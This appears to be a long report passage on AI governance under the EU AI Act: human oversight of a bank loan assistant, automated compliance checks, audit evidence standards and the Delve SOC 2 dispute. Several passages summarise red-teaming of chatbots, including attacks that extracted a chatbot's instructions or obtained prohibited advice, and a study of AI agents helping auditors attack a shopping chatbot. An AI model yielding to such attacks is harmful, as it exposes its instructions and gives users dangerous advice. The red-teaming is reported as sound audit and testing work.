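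The bank could write a similar plan for replacing its hosted model. The new model might have to agree with experienced officers on at least 97% of 1,000 test files and change no group's refusal rate by more than one percentage point. It would then run in ten branches for a week, with the old model ready to be switched back on. If the new model failed any test, the bank would keep the old one.

There are two reasons for caution. The FDA reviews a plan before anyone relies on it, but the provider of a credit assessment system carries out its own conformity assessment under Article 43. A bank could therefore write a plan loose enough to permit almost anything. A plan also covers only one system. In CERRE's hospital example, a planned recalibration makes a tool that scores patients' surgical risk more accurate, but it could disrupt an anaesthesia advice system and a ward alarm that other companies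 had tested with the old scores.

### Does a person in the loop amount to control?

When asked how they control a system, organisations often point to the person who makes the final decision. They are assuming that this person sees the case before the decision takes effect, has information the system didn't supply and time to use it, disagrees when the system is wrong, and can then change the outcome. They are also assuming that control over individual cases amounts to control over the system.

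The loan officer saw the complainant's draft before the bank refused her. Faster systems may not leave time for this. Paul and Nandy give the example of an agent that retrieves documents, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds, which is too fast for a person to intervene unless software makes the agent wait.

The officer's information was the main problem in March. The draft cited a 35% limit, and the policy page the assistant had fetched gave the same figure, so she would have found no discrepancy by comparing them. She needed to get revision 7 from somewhere other than the assistant.

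The officer probably had enough time, since a branch with twenty applications a day isn't obviously rushed, but she had the draft open for only 41 seconds. The experiments give little reason to assume that she would have disagreed even if she had thought about it for longer. Her authority depends on how the bank treats officers who slow things down. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that employees working under a throughput target be able to override a system without harming their careers.

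All five of these conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in 59%.

The assumption that single cases add up is the weakest. An officer who spotted the old limit could have rescued this applicant and perhaps a few others at her branch. She couldn't have repaired the nightly update, halted the assistant elsewhere or found the other people it affected. The central credit team wouldn't have closed the gap either. If referrals had nothing to do with the fault, the team would have received two or three of each day's fifty wrongful refusals, and even perfect reviewers would have let the other 47 or so go out. (Referring every application near the limit would have worked far better, though only because the fault happened to be there.)

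The officer is still useful because she may notice something no rule anticipated, such as a second job missing from the income figure, and because she gives the applicant someone to question. But her approval is only one of the five powers, and an examiner should ask who at the bank holds the other four and when they last used them.

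## Automated governance checks and staff workload

A loan officer reading drafts in March couldn't have seen that the nightly policy update had stopped working. A short program could have compared the assistant's copy of the policy with the current one and alerted somebody the morning after the update first failed. An automated check like this compares a system or its records with a written rule and stores the outcome. Vendors sell these checks largely as a way to save staff time. The checks remove some work but also create new work, often for different people.

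### From a record to a task

The tool starts by collecting records from the bank's other systems, such as the assistant's log, the list of approved versions and the hash of the document collection. In Bandara and colleagues' proposed design, it connects with temporary, read-only credentials. Older compliance tools collect settings from cloud services and login systems. This works well for questions with stable answers, such as whether staff need a second password. But no setting shows how often an AI system makes things up, so this tool also has to send the system test questions and score its answers.

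The tool then compares what it has collected with the bank's rules. Policy as code means rules written so that software can evaluate them and return pass or fail. Paul and Nandy write theirs in Rego, the language of a free program called Open Policy Agent. One of their rules requires a reassessment if a system's documents have changed since the last one. In plain pseudocode, the bank's version might be:

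```
every night:
    current  = hash of the document collection in use
    assessed = hash recorded at the last assessment

    if the tool cannot read either hash:   outcome = ERROR
    else if current equals assessed:       outcome = PASS
    else:                                  outcome = FAIL

    store the outcome, both hashes, the time and the rule's version

    if outcome is FAIL:    open task "Reassess the assistant"
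    if outcome is ERROR:   open task "Repair this check"
```

Without the ERROR outcome, a tool that had lost access to the collection might go on recording passes.

The task goes to a named person, although software can handle part of the response. In Paul and Nandy's framework, the tool reruns its robustness tests within four hours of the mildest warning signs. For more serious signs, a person also reviews the risks within 48 hours. If monthly tests find that the model has gained a new ability, the organisation repeats the whole assessment.

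This rule would not have caught the March fault. The bank's collection normally changes every night, so the rule would have opened a task almost every day in February. When the update failed on 1 March, the collection stopped changing, and the rule would have returned PASS for the rest of the month. To catch the fault, the bank needs a rule that compares the assistant's collection with the policy team's current files.

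### Turning "appropriate" into a number

Two hashes either match or they don't, but much of the AI Act is vaguer. Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without giving a figure. Paul and Nandy's answer is to make the provider declare a threshold and record where it came from:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_baseline is the pass rate the provider claims in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate. The minimum, τ_floor, comes from a published benchmark or from a standard cited in the Official Journal, once one exists.

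Suppose the bank claims in its documentation that the assistant resists 96% of attempts to manipulate it. If the bank tolerates a drop of three percentage points and the floor is 90%, the assistant must score at least 93%. If the bank had claimed 91%, the subtraction would give 88%, so the floor of 90% would apply.

A provider can therefore make its own test easier by claiming less, down to the floor. The choice of floor is also debatable. But an examiner can see all three numbers and dispute them, which is much harder when an engineer has typed "0.9" into a script without explanation.

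The measurement also adds uncertainty. If the assistant's true rate of resisting attacks is 95%, it will still score below 93% on a 200-attack test about 8% of the time by chance, and the check would then block a sound release.

Paul and Nandy treat the Act's "possible biases" in a similar way. They pick eight measurable features of a chatbot's advice, including how often it hedges and how many figures it gives. They change only the user's implied age, income, region or gender, and test whether any feature shifts. They acknowledge that the test will miss biases that don't show up in these eight features.

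### Shared formats for rules and results

If every tool stores its outcomes in its own format, an examiner who visits ten banks has to learn ten formats. Cybersecurity has a shared format, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST develops. It has six kinds of document: a library of controls, a selection of them for a particular use, a description of how a product implements them, a test plan, the test results, and a plan for fixing failures.

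*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) extends OSCAL with 16 properties for AI. Some specify the metric, the threshold, and whether the software should respond to a failure by blocking the work, sending a warning or only logging it. Others record the reasoning, such as the risk behind the check, the source of the threshold and the people consulted about it.

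A trial of the format ran five checks on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 German loan records. The model passed four and failed the fifth, which compared outcomes across age groups. Its ratio was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. The software automatically recorded the failure as a risk and opened a repair task. In blocking mode, it would also have halted training.

The gender check passed narrowly, with a ratio of 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80. But the paper also lists rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which give a failing ratio of 0.787. The paper doesn't explain the difference. OSCAL makes it easy to find the number the software compared, but someone still has to confirm that it was the right number.

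The first author founded the company that develops the tool. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested a simple statistical model and a medical imaging system, and they leave language models to future work. The 40–70% cost savings they mention come from an earlier article on compliance technology, not from their tests.

ETSI, a European standards body, has specified a procedure for such checks in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026). People first list the requirements that apply to a system. They translate each one into a metric, a threshold and a frequency, and justify the threshold by the system's use and risk. Software then takes the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and reports the results whenever a new model goes live, on a schedule, and after events such as a sudden shift in the data. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) had already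 tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images. As ETSI makes clear, the AI Act doesn't require the method.

In one of ETSI's worked examples, a customer support assistant must not leak personal data. The ideal threshold is zero, but detection software raises too many false alarms to make that practical, so the fictional company allows 0.5%. The company measures a rate of 0.3%, so the assistant passes. At the loan assistant's volume, a 0.3% rate would mean 30 flagged drafts a day, and the bank would have to decide whether to have staff read them.

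### Language models as assessors

Someone has to read a document to judge whether it describes adequate risk management, because no simple comparison can settle the question. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can make this kind of judgement. They generated 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for compliance with one article of the AI Act, and ten models then did the same.

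The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on all but seven excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, was far too lenient, scoring above the median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on 1.7%. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient but worse on the other measures.

These models date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable. But a better model can't remove the considerable disagreement among the lawyers. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three lawyers gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that matched the median would report full compliance, and the bank wouldn't learn that one lawyer had concluded the opposite.

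Some models wrongly reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by five language models reviewing another model's work on 19 compliance tasks. The reviewers caught nearly all the errors, since the contrary evidence was always visible. But some rejected more of the correct work when they received a more detailed account of the steps the first model claimed to have taken. In about 60% of the false alarms where the evidence was unlabelled, the stated reason was that the reviewer could not tell which option a piece of evidence supported. A bank that gives such a reviewer longer records should therefore label them clearly, or its staff will spend the time they saved on clearing false alarms.

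*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit that sensibly divided the work between a language model, ordinary code and a person. The model set aside low-priority pages and examined the rest. The code then removed or downgraded findings that lacked a minimum of evidence. A person had to confirm each case before anyone could make a public claim about a page or an insurer.

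### The 72-hour audit repeated in 18 hours

Paul and Nandy ran the best-documented test of automated checks under the AI Act, using their own framework. It has 43 checks: nine on robustness, eight on risk, five on output, and seven each on data, human oversight and logging. They ran the checks on two company systems: the advisory chatbot that gives 12,000 answers a day and a marketing text generator.

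A team of lawyers and engineers had spent 72 hours auditing the chatbot by hand and confirmed eight problems. The automated checks found the same eight. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what the software leaves unresolved, and helps explain what staff still spend time on.

| Problem in the chatbot | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Staff rebuilt the document collection without reassessing the chatbot, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% | Whether 7.1% is tolerable, and which documents caused the rise |
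| The log omitted the temperature setting, so nobody could explain contradictory answers | Whether past users received harmful advice |
| Staff reviewed only 50 answers a day | How large a fault the sample must be able to detect |
| Nobody had tested it against attacks; of 200, 23% extracted its instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice | Which attacks matter in practice |
| A third of its 42,000 expert training examples had no recorded source | Whether to trace, replace or drop them |
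| Nobody had tested for bias; three of the eight features varied with the user's implied background | Whether the differences are unjustified |
| The risk register's 14 entries omitted an ability the model had gained in training | Whether that ability is dangerous |
| Staff edited the instructions three times in eight weeks without a compliance review | Whether any of the edits mattered |

The automated audit took 18 hours, 14 of which were human review of the failures. Almost all of the time saved was therefore in gathering evidence. On the marketing generator, the automated checks again matched the manual audit, and each found four problems. One was a safety filter that blocked 99.2% of plainly harmful text but passed 34% of 150 subtly misleading claims.

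Running the checks more often may matter more than saving staff hours. On Paul and Nandy's 500 test questions, the chatbot's made-up answers rose from 16 to about 35 over three rebuilds. Chance alone would rarely produce an increase that large. The hash rule flagged the first rebuild, while the manual audit took place only once a quarter. The 43 checks together add about 45 minutes to a release.

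Paul and Nandy tested their own tool on two systems, a very small sample. They also decided what counted as a failure, based on their own reading of the Act. The comparison treats the manual audit as correct, so it can't reveal problems that both methods missed. They don't report how many of the tool's alarms were false, and their figure for audit labour excludes the time spent writing and adjusting 43 rules. They also urge readers to prepare for a deadline of 2 August 2026, which lawmakers have since postponed.

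The saving depends heavily on how long a bank's manual assessments take now. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a manual assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs about €7,500 per system. A bank that spends two and a half working days, or 20 hours, would save two hours with an 18-hour automated audit. The estimates and the 72-hour audit probably cover different amounts of work, but a bank should still measure its own baseline before relying on anyone else's percentage saving.

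### Other evidence on the burden

Many of the figures in circulation come from people who are selling something or promoting a framework. Bandara and colleagues, some of whom work for firms in the field, write that collecting evidence by hand typically takes more than 100 hours per audit, but they did not measure this.

In *Agile V*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) estimate that their framework for AI-assisted engineering, which produces audit documents along the way, cuts costs by a factor of 10 to 50. They delivered one small project of about 500 lines of code and compared its cost with $15,600, a formula's estimate of what a conventional team would have spent. Their headline estimate counts only one round of work, about $600, although the project took two. Including the second round and the 8 to 16 hours they allow for learning the framework, priced at their hourly rate, lowers the factor to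 between four and seven.

Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, report a more modest measurement of their own tool. The tool uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with five laws and policies, which takes under two minutes and costs about $3. But the twelve practitioners in their study needed 28.4 minutes on average to write the description, so human work still took up more than nine-tenths of the total time.

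Yang and colleagues also list vendors' prices for commercial tools, including $799 a month for VerifyWise and $170,000 a year for Collibra's product. If a tool saved a bank 54 hours a quarter on a single system, VerifyWise would cost about $44 per hour saved and Collibra's product about $787. A bank with fifty systems could find Collibra's price reasonable.

The largest public trial of automated governance checks concerns cloud security, not AI. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, began a pilot called 20x in 2025 that replaces long written descriptions with automated tests. The programme aims to automate more than 80% of its requirements, according to FedTech (2026), and pilot participants have gained approval in under two months, a process that previously took more than a year.

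Automation alone doesn't explain that improvement, because FedRAMP (2025) also cut its final review to under 30 days on the traditional route after moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 companies submitted complete packages to the pilot, but the programme finished reviewing only 13 during the phase. The companies had to involve their engineers heavily, and independent assessors needed an entirely new way of working.

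In the second phase, which ended in March 2026, assessors were still unsure how deeply they should test. FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went much faster when companies used consistent formats, explained the purpose of each piece of evidence and defined exactly what counted as a failure. Reviews also went faster when the assessor had examined the checks' code. Each of these practices takes time, but neither recap reports how many hours.

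A study of open-source software shows more directly how work can move from one group to another. Volunteer maintainers decide which outside contributions a project accepts, and AI coding agents now produce contributions faster than maintainers can review them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 50 projects in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* and found none with complete rules for such contributions. They designed a file, stored with the project, that states how risky each part of the code is and what evidence a contributor must supply.

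With material prepared under these rules, reviewers identified a contribution's risk level correctly in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 with ordinary material. They rated the new material's support at 6.14 out of 7, against 3.27 for the ordinary material. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since the new material stated the project's risk categories and the ordinary material often didn't. The maintainers' job also became easier because contributors did more work beforehand. In a separate test, 15 contributors and their coding agents prepared 45 evidence packages, 41 of which met the format's strict requirements.

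More checking can also reduce the total workload, up to a point. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a fraud team that lets software decide some transactions alone and checks a share of those decisions. On one data set, checking 5% of them left people reviewing 27.0% of all transactions. Raising the share to 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, because the team gained enough evidence to trust the software with more cases. At 20% the total rose to 29.5%, and at 30% to 37.6%, because the extra checks added more work than they saved. The best rate was different on other data, so a bank would have to find its own.

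### What false alarms cost

The following calculation is illustrative. It uses Paul and Nandy's 43 checks, as if all of them ran on every release, and their figure of 54 hours saved per audit, with one audit a quarter. The other numbers are assumptions.

Suppose each of the 43 checks wrongly fails 2% of sound releases, independently of the others. The chance that a sound release passes all 43 is 0.98⁴³, or 42%, so the other 58% raise at least one false alarm. A team that makes 20 releases a month makes 60 a quarter and gets 60 × 43 × 0.02 ≈ 52 false alarms. If each takes an hour to investigate, they use 52 of the team's 54 hours.

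| False failures per check | Releases with a false alarm | Hours lost per quarter | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19% | 13 | 41 hours |
| 1% | 35% | 26 | 28 hours |
| 2% | 58% | 52 | 2 hours |
| 5% | 89% | 129 | −75 hours |

The comparison makes the tool look slightly worse than it is. For the same hours, the bank gets 60 checked releases instead of one audit. Checks also tend to fail together, for example when the log store is down, and an engineer can then clear several alarms at once.

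False alarms can reduce engineers' attention as well as take up their time. If two real faults occur in a quarter alongside 52 false alarms, 96% of the alarms are false, and an engineer who has closed dozens of false alarms will probably look less carefully at the next one.

The team could raise an alarm only when a check fails twice in a row. If the failures are pure chance, this reduces the 52 false alarms to about one. But it weakens the check, because a test that catches a real fault 80% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 64% of the time. It also doesn't prevent false alarms that recur on every run, such as a changed hash caused by an added space.

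Running only the checks that a change could affect would be better. If a typical release needs 10 of the 43 checks, false alarms take 12 hours a quarter. The hash rule needs a separate fix because a collection that changes every night would produce about 90 tasks a quarter. The bank could have software rerun a fixed set of test questions after each change and alert a person only if the score falls.

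### Who saves the time and who loses it

The savings and the new work mostly fall to different teams.

| Work | Change | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting screenshots, version numbers and approvals | Shrinks a lot | Compliance staff |
| Writing rules and keeping them current | Grows | Engineers, with lawyers |
| Sorting false alarms from real ones | Grows | Engineers on duty |
| Deciding what a real failure means | Grows, as checks find more | Compliance staff and the system's owner |
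| Preparing labelled evidence in a set format | Grows | Engineers, suppliers and contributors |
| Examining the code of the checks | New | Outside assessors |

Rules need upkeep because laws, systems and file locations change. The program that updated the bank's policy pages stopped working because someone had moved a folder, and a check that reads the same folder would fail for the same reason. If each of the 43 rules needs two hours of upkeep a year, that adds about 21 hours a quarter. In the 2% case, the bank as a whole would then spend 19 more hours than it did on manual audits.

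The head of compliance would still see 54 hours saved, while the head of engineering would see 73 hours of extra work. If compliance chooses the tool and reports on its success, the bank may believe it is saving time. The bank can check this by having both departments record their hours for a quarter before the purchase and a quarter after it.

Smaller organisations also find it harder to staff this work. ETSI expects an organisation to have people who can turn legal requirements into metrics, engineers who understand the AI system in depth, and a named owner for its risks. A large bank can spread those salaries over many systems. A lender with one AI assistant and two engineers would have to hire the expertise or buy a vendor's ready-made rules. If it bought the rules, it might have nobody on staff who could tell whether they suit its assistant.

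## Automated checks and the quality of audit evidence

A lender that buys ready-made rules can collect many passing results without knowing whether the rules suit its assistant. An examiner then has to decide how strong that evidence is. Financial auditors have long faced the same problem with invoices and bank statements, and their professional standards set out how to judge evidence.

### Enough, relevant and reliable

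In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1105* requires them to obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence.

Sufficiency is the quantity of audit evidence. Auditors need more evidence where the risk is higher, and less corroboration where the evidence is good. But collecting more of the same evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. For example, thirty screenshots of one settings page are hardly better than one.

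Appropriate evidence is relevant and reliable. Relevance is its connection to the claim, which depends on the design of the test, its timing and the level of detail. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable outside source rather than only from the company, and if the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else. Original documents are more reliable than copies, and a company's electronic records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over them.

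The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of those records, or to test the controls that are supposed to ensure both. A newer paragraph, 10A, covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to its auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed it or whether the controls over it work. The PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) applies this to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

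The version number in the model company's reply to the loan assistant comes from outside the bank, but it reaches the examiner through the bank's log. The examiner should therefore check that nobody changed it on the way.

AS 1105 also allows auditors to test every item in a population, for instance when software can do the testing effectively. In CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis*, Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, says such analysis can provide persuasive evidence. But the PCAOB's inspectors had found auditors who failed to evaluate the company's data properly, or the items their software had picked out.

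Much of the rest of the world uses ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It defines sufficiency and appropriateness in nearly the same way, and the current version has applied since the end of 2009. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed revising it and two related standards. The draft redefines audit evidence for a digital environment (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*). Comments are due by 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*), and the IAASB plans to issue the final text in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026).

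Both standards govern audits of company accounts, and neither requires anyone to examine a loan assistant this way. Their tests of evidence are still useful for examining a loan assistant because they don't depend on what the evidence is about.

### A nightly check and a quarterly screenshot

Suppose the bank claims that the assistant used the current lending policy throughout the first quarter of 2026. The bank could support this claim with a nightly check that compares the assistant's document collection with the policy team's files. Or a compliance officer could open the assistant's settings page once a quarter and save a screenshot of the policy version it shows.

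| Test | Nightly automated check | Quarterly screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Covers all 90 nights | Covers one moment |
| Relevance | Good if the rule compares the right files | Shows what the page displayed, which may differ from what the assistant fetched |
| Reliability of the source | The bank wrote the rule and runs the software | A bank employee chose the moment and cropped the picture |
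| Time | Software records it, though its clock could be wrong | Often only the employee's word |
| Repeating the test | The examiner can rerun it on saved files | The examiner can't go back to that day |

The outdated revision was in use from 2 to 31 March, or 30 of the quarter's 90 days. A screenshot taken on a random day would therefore have had a one in three chance of showing the fault, and only someone who knew that revision 7 existed would have recognized it. In practice the employee picks the day, and the odds are worse if they look for one when everything seems in order.

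Software could also check each of the quarter's 900,000 applications by comparing the revision the assistant fetched with the revision in force, which would remove sampling error. But software can only check the applications in the data it receives. Decisions that officers made with a consumer chatbot would be missing, and the report would still show 100% coverage. The examiner therefore needs an independent total, such as the number of decision letters the bank sent.

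Being able to repeat a check is an advantage. Auditors use the term reperformance for independently carrying out a control that company staff originally performed. An examiner with the saved files can recalculate the hashes for 12 March without relying on the bank's word for the result. The examiner can't do this if the bank kept only the word PASS.

Screenshots have one advantage over automated checks, which report only what their rules cover. A person has to look at the page, so the officer might notice a warning banner or a "last updated" date of 28 February, even though nobody had asked about either.

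A mistake in a rule also does more damage than a mistake in a screenshot, because every run of the check repeats it. For example, the rule that calls for a reassessment whenever the documents change would have kept passing throughout March, and the results would have looked like a month of evidence.

### Three thousand approvals at two seconds each

An automated check can also work as designed while the safeguard it tests fails. Suppose the bank tells its regulator that a person reviews every refusal before it goes out. The software stores a "human approved" field with the employee's name and the time. Every night, a check tests whether an authorised employee approved each of the day's 3,000 refusals before the bank sent the letter, and all 3,000 pass.

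The log also shows when the employee opened each draft, and every approval came two seconds later. Reading a 250-word draft takes about a minute. At two seconds each, one employee can approve the whole day's refusals in 100 minutes. The same refusals would take 300 hours at six minutes each, which is the time the central credit team needs per case.

The evidence is sufficient because it covers every refusal. It is also reliable, since an authorised employee pressed the button each time and a tamper-evident log could show that nobody had altered the entries. The problem is relevance, because the bank claimed that a person reviewed each refusal and the field records only that someone pressed the button.

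The check would return the same result whether or not the employee read anything, so an examiner who starts out 70% confident that the reviews are genuine should still be 70% confident after 3,000 passes. The time spent on each draft is more informative. If 95% of teams that review properly have a median time per draft above one minute, compared with 10% of teams that don't, then a median above one minute would raise the examiner's confidence from 70% to about 96%.

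The bank might respond by requiring every approval to take at least a minute, which would catch the present pattern. But an employee with 3,000 drafts to clear could open several at once, wait, and then approve them all, so the recorded times would no longer show how long the employee spent on each draft.

Planting drafts with known errors tests whether the employee's review catches them. If the employee approves all 20 of 20 planted drafts, the examiner can be 95% confident that the true catch rate for such errors is below 14%. The examiner should choose the errors, because the bank has an incentive to plant obvious ones.

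### AI assistance for the auditors

Auditors can also approve work without much thought. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a system in which AI agents help a person search for faults in a shopping chatbot. One agent suggests messages that might make the chatbot misbehave, such as a question about which supplements could replace a mother's blood sugar medication. Another agent, the Detector, reads the conversation and flags possible failures, each with a category and risk level. A third drafts the audit report. The human auditor decides which messages to send, which failures are real and what to submit.

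The auditors were 71 students on one university course, most of whom had never done this kind of testing. Each worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the agents.

| Result | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks, all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
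| Attacks the auditor rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. The agents didn't introduce any strategy that the students as a group had missed without them. They mainly helped individual students try more of the known strategies, although six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking.

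The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attacks. Students entered the same failure category as the Detector in 96% of those cases and the same severity in 81%. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without edits. One student said that with the AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

The rise in the success rate is hard to interpret because the students judged whether their own attacks had succeeded. When they worked with the agents, they made that judgement alongside a Detector that flagged nearly everything. Some of the increase may therefore come from students counting attacks as successful more readily. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved the agents.

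The 96% figure doesn't prove blind deference either. The Detector could have been right, and students could choose in advance which failure types to target, which makes matching labels more likely. Students also can't have accepted every flag, since they counted only 51 successes. They must have counted at least 224 of the flagged attacks as unsuccessful, even though they usually entered the Detector's category. The paper doesn't explain why. A matching category in such records therefore doesn't prove that a person agreed the chatbot had failed.

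The unedited reports raise the same problem as the two-second approvals. A reader can see that a person submitted the report, but not whether they reached its conclusion themselves. Park and colleagues recommend recording which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor changed, and which agent versions were in use.

They also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. By then the system could handle longer conversations, which the students had not tried. The practitioners wanted to see what the audit had covered as well as what it had found, and to repeat a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", meaning the agents that attack a system to find its faults. If an audit finds half as many failures after an update, the chatbot may have improved,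 or the Detector may have changed.

Four interviews can't establish what practitioners in general want, but these requests fit the accounting standards well. Coverage concerns sufficiency, repeating an attack is reperformance, and evaluating the agents tests the controls over electronic evidence.

### Language models as compliance assessors

A bank could also ask a language model whether its documentation complies with the AI Act. In the AIReg-Bench test, the best model came close to the lawyers' median scores.

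That result measures how well a model judges the content of documentation. It can't show whether the documentation is true, and the systems documented in AIReg-Bench didn't exist. A lawyer and a model could both give the top score to a statement that the assistant always works from the current lending policy, even though that statement was false for most of March.

Under AS 1105, asking company staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. A model that reads only the company's own description is in much the same position as an auditor who has only asked staff. It is more useful if it can also search the log and policy history for evidence that contradicts the description.

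Adding more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly passes 10% of deficient documents. If three models made their mistakes independently, only one deficient document in a thousand would get past all three. But if half of each model's mistakes come from a kind of wording that misleads every model, at least 5% of deficient documents will get through however many models the bank adds.

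A benchmark score also can't show whether a tool improves real audits, and audit firms may not know either. In 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed how the six largest firms approve and monitor automated tools and found that they did not formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality. A firm could find out by having a second team repeat some audits without the tool and comparing the problems each team found. That would be expensive, but without some such comparison a firm has little basis for promising that AI will improve its audits.

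### The Delve allegations

A 2026 dispute over Delve, a compliance company, showed how much it can matter who writes an auditor's conclusions. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security reports, mainly SOC 2 reports, which many US business customers require from their suppliers. An independent accountant examines a company's security controls and issues the report. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, often several months.

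In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former customer accused the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. The post relies largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' reports. According to DeepDelver, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software. All 259 Type II reports allegedly had identical test conclusions, including one with the same missing word.

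Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors issue the reports, that its supposed evidence consists of standard templates, and that customers can choose their own auditors. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, describes the posts as a smear campaign built on stolen data, fabricated claims and selective screenshots. He also apologises for falling short of the company's own standards. He promises free repeat audits, says Delve is removing audit firms that don't meet its standards, and announces a halt to any automation that interacts with audit work.

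The shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud, since companies that start from the same template often describe their security in the same words. The identical conclusions are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports allegedly stated that the company had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles during the period. Even if 98% of companies could truthfully say this, the chance that all 259 could is about one in 190. If only 90% could, the chance is less than one in 700 billion. Kaushik's statement doesn't specifically address these conclusions.

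However, Delve described the leaked documents as drafts in an earlier email to customers, and DeepDelver also calls many of them drafts, so an auditor could in principle have tested each company and replaced the standard text before signing. DeepDelver says some drafts already contained conclusions before the customer had described its own systems, which looks bad, but the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would be much better evidence of what the auditors did.

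DeepDelver's anonymity makes the account less reliable, as would a commercial motive if there was one. But DeepDelver also makes the unflattering admissions that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet while customers relied on them. If the data was stolen, as Delve says, that would matter legally, but it wouldn't make the documents false.

No publicly known court ruling or criminal charge has settled the matter. The clearest professional response has come from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, which oversees firms' reviews of one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* doesn't name Delve, but it warns that an auditor's SOC 2 engagements don't meet professional standards when their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical. Reviewers who see signs of trouble may now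 compare several reports, often about five, because a single file can look sound. The AICPA also planned to contact review teams early, starting on 1 June.

### When the tool vendor stands close to the auditor

The worst allegations, if true, describe an old kind of fraud. Anyone can invent board minutes with a word processor, and a dishonest auditor can sign a false report without special software. Automation would mainly have made it easier to repeat the same false statements for hundreds of companies.

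The commercial arrangement would be a concern even if every allegation were false. A tool vendor sells its software to a company, stores the company's evidence and often introduces the auditor. Suppose an audit firm gets 80 of its 100 clients through one vendor. The firm knows it could lose most of its business if it became known for finding problems, even if the vendor never says so. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's customers went through two audit firms over six months, though Delve disputes that it limited customers' choice of auditor.

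The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists other arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence. A vendor might bundle the audit with its software and set its fee, impose a deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. A contract might also bar the auditor from criticising the vendor, which could stop the auditor from telling a client that the tool doesn't work. If safeguards can't deal with a significant threat, the auditor should turn down the work or end the arrangement.

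Auditors were already under pressure to work quickly before Delve. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that the company may have industrialised an existing problem, as competing vendors promised to cut months of work to days. Buyers contributed too. DeepDelver reports that quite a few large customers never opened the SOC 2 report they had asked for, and a supplier has little reason to pay for a careful audit if nobody reads the report.

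An auditor who knows where a tool stores evidence can work faster, and the AICPA guidance accepts this as a legitimate saving. The bank could keep much of that benefit and still protect the audit by choosing the auditor itself and paying the fee directly. The auditor should write the tests before seeing the tool's results, and sample records directly from the bank's systems instead of the vendor's dashboard. IANS suggests asking vendors what the auditor can access and at what stage.

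### "No person touched it"

Vendors can still argue that automated evidence is more trustworthy than manual evidence because people make mistakes and sometimes lie, and an automated check keeps those mistakes and lies out by collecting evidence without human involvement.

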